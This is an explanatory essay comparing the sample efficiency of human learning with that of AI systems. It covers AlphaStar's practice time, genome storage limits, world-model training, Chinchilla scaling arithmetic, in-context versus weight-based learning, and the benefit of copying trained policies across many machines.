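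12 learners × 25,000 steps a second × 0.369 seconds of play per step × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years

A person can become competitive in well under a year of play. Even a 20-year-old's life is only 1/665 of AlphaStar's 13,300 years of practice, so counting childhood as practice doesn't come close to closing the gap. However, that total covers 12 learners, which had about 1,100 years each. AlphaStar might also have managed with less, since simulated play was easy enough to generate that its designers had little reason to limit it.

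### What evolution could have passed on

Human learning might also be quick because evolution did most of the training in advance. Patel objects that the genome is too small to store the result. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, but that allows a byte for each of its 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities and needs only two bits, so the genome holds about 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Storing the strength of each synapse in just one bit would take about 19 terabytes, or 25,000 times the size of the genome.

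The genome therefore can't list a brain's connections the way a file lists the weights of a trained network. Patel thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, while the connections form during life. The genome could still provide a large head start, because a short program can produce an elaborate structure. The LessWrong essay suggests that a few hundred lines of code might be enough to train a human-level AI, given sufficient computing power, and the genome's 0.75 gigabytes is far more than that.

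Innate drives need little storage. Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that hunger, pain, curiosity and responses to other people act as a built-in reward function, which steers a child towards what is worth learning long before the child can reach any distant goal. The novelty bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge did something similar for agents, but those agents still practised for months or years. Human drives may be much better than a simple novelty bonus, but according to the LessWrong essay, Byrnes also doubts that they explain much of the gap.

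### Practising in the head

A learner with a world model can practise without acting. One of the LessWrong essay's best examples is Dreamer 4, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes thousands of decisions in a row. It trained on 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised inside its own simulation, without playing the real game during training. It did substantially better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. The essay proposes that the brain does something similar, while the usual training of language models does not.

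Byrnes thinks imagined practice should be included in the count. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If it turned out that AlphaZero needed only 100 of these to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, Byrnes would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. People can't add millions of imagined games to their experience, because replaying a chess game in their head takes nearly all their attention. Another commenter suggested that the brain might rehearse unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes doesn't find this plausible.

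Whether to count imagined practice depends on the question. An engineer needs to count only real falls, because a robot can't break its leg in an imagined one. Comparing the brain with an algorithm requires counting both real and imagined attempts. Patel makes the same distinction in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, where he says that whether EfficientZero learns more efficiently than people depends on how one measures efficiency.

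The lack of a world model also can't explain why self-driving cars need so much data. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that Waymo and Tesla both train their software in simulators learned from data, which are a kind of world model.

### How much a bigger brain would help

The LessWrong essay gives more weight to brain size. It compares the brain's 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, one of the largest language models. If a synapse is worth about one parameter, the brain is 15 times as big. Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, so the strength of this explanation depends on how much less data a model 15 times as big would need.

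A 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as the Chinchilla paper, fitted a formula to the training of language models:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

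Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to N × D. For a given amount of computation, a 1% larger model therefore has to make do with about 1% less data. At the compute-optimal point, where the loss is lowest for that computation, the gain from the larger model exactly cancels the loss from having less data:

α × A/Nᵅ = β × B/Dᵝ

If the two exponents are equal, so are the two terms. An infinitely large model would remove the size term altogether. The data term could then double without raising the loss, so the model could use a smaller amount of data, D′, where

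(D/D′)ᵝ = 2, or D/D′ = 2^(1/β)

If the two exponents are equal, a value of 0.35 gives a 7.2-fold saving and 0.30 gives a 10.1-fold saving. If they differ, the saving is (1 + β/α)^(1/β). Patel uses the Chinchilla paper's constants and gets a roughly 10-fold saving.

If both exponents are one third, a model 15 times larger needs about a quarter as much data, and an infinitely large one needs an eighth as much. Both savings are far smaller than the 100,000-fold gap between the number of words models and people need, so if people followed this formula, brain size would explain very little of that gap.

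Size matters much more when a model is too small. By the same formula, a model at a quarter of the compute-optimal size needs 14 times as much data to reach the same loss, and one at an eighth of the compute-optimal size can't reach it with any amount of data. This supports the LessWrong essay's explanation of self-driving cars. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, or 1/4,700 of the number of synapses in a brain. If driving follows a similar formula, more miles of data will improve a car's driving only up to a limit set by the size of its onboard network.

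That assumption is doubtful because the formula describes how language models learn to predict text, and it may not apply to robots, whose own actions determine what data they collect. The formula also doesn't show where people fall on the curve. Language models have been better than people at predicting the next token since at least 2022, so a person with 200 million words of experience doesn't match their loss with less data. People are better at learning to reason and act, which the formula doesn't measure.

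It could also fail for a network trained differently. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that the brain resembles an enormous network trained on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, with very large adjustments at each step. Byrnes accepts that size is a coherent explanation for the gap, but he thinks it is wrong because the brain differs from a language model in too many other ways. For instance, the brain keeps learning throughout life, and the circuits of its cortex look nothing like a language model's layers.

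### A better learning rule

Nobody knows the rule by which the brain changes its connections. It almost certainly isn't backpropagation, the standard method for neural networks, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts all the weights together. According to the LessWrong essay, the brain's rule is probably not much better. Researchers have designed several rules that real nerve cells could follow, but none matches backpropagation on large models. That counts against those rules, but it is only weak evidence about the one the brain uses.

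Byrnes expects an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning, which would involve more than a new way to adjust weights. This idea is behind *Foom & Doom 1*, his 2025 post about a "brain in a box in a basement". The LessWrong essay quotes his guess that one gaming GPU could be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, but puts the requirement at least 1,000 times higher. Byrnes replied that he bases his guess more on how much computing he thinks the brain does than on sample efficiency.

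Ordinary training methods leave room for improvement, since companies have usually found it cheaper to add new text than to learn more from the text they have. In one experiment described in the LessWrong essay, researchers trained a language model first on patterns from simple grid simulations and then on normal text. About 160 million tokens of these patterns helped more than an extra 1.6 billion tokens of web text did. In another, a model wrote new documents based on related pairs in its training data, which provided up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text. These gains are much smaller than the gap Patel describes.

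### The first task and the next one

Some of the disagreement comes from conflating two kinds of efficiency. Total efficiency counts all the experience a system has learned from since it started, while marginal efficiency counts only the extra experience it needs for the next task. A system can require an enormous amount of pretraining and still learn its next task from a few examples.

Patel's word count and AlphaStar's 13,300 years measure totals. GPT-6 Astra's low action counts on ARC-AGI-3 measure marginal efficiency, since they leave out its training. Much of the LessWrong essay's evidence about language models is also about marginal efficiency, such as their ability to pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example. The popular driving comparison mixes the two, because it compares a teenager's 20 hours, a marginal figure, with a fleet's total mileage.

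Patel argues that models are also inefficient at learning each additional skill. Companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples of each new skill for their models, he says, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. In reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. But companies spend this much to make a skill reliable for every customer, so we can't infer from it how few examples a model would need for basic competence.

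Patel and the LessWrong essay also describe different ways of learning. The experts' examples change a model's weights, whereas a new notation in the prompt affects only the current session. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this second kind, in-context learning, much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, though it has large weaknesses.

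Learning by updating a model's weights can be especially slow when the only feedback is whether a long attempt succeeded. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that models learning from reasoning longer than 10,000 tokens gained less than 0.0001 bits per token generated.

In-context learning has a different drawback, because it takes more memory with every token and the model loses what it learned when the session ends. In his later essay, Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized language model, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. Its weights hold only about 0.075 bits for every token of its training data, some 35 million times less. The context keeps enough detail for the model to learn from one example, but people can also keep what matters from a single experience for years. One remedy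 Patel discusses is to train the original model to make the predictions it made at the end of a long session, so that its weights absorb what it learned.

### One learner, many copies

Poor sample efficiency matters less when many machines can share what one learns. Suppose a robot needs 10,000 hours of practice to learn a job and a person needs 20, so the robot needs 500 times as much. If a company copies the trained policy to 10,000 identical robots, that is one hour of practice per robot, whereas 10,000 people would need 200,000 hours in total. Patel accepts this point about language models, whose training cost companies can spread over billions of sessions. The LessWrong essay likewise predicts that models will automate many jobs even if they always need 100 times as much data as people.

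Copying helps less when the copies face different conditions. The joystick robot's policies could do much worse on another machine that differed only slightly, and each workplace has its own equipment and habits. Patel argues that a person may learn a lot from one session of work, but that session gives a model too little data to improve its weights.

Some skills also can't be practiced thousands of times from the same starting point. A thousand copies of a coding agent can try the same programming problem at once. But nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times to find out which decision made the difference, and each one may take months. The problem is milder for robot arms, but someone still has to put the objects back after every attempt.

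Forethought estimates that for a common job, 1,000 people could give an AI system about 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months. If only one person does a job, the system would have to learn by watching that person, as an apprentice does.
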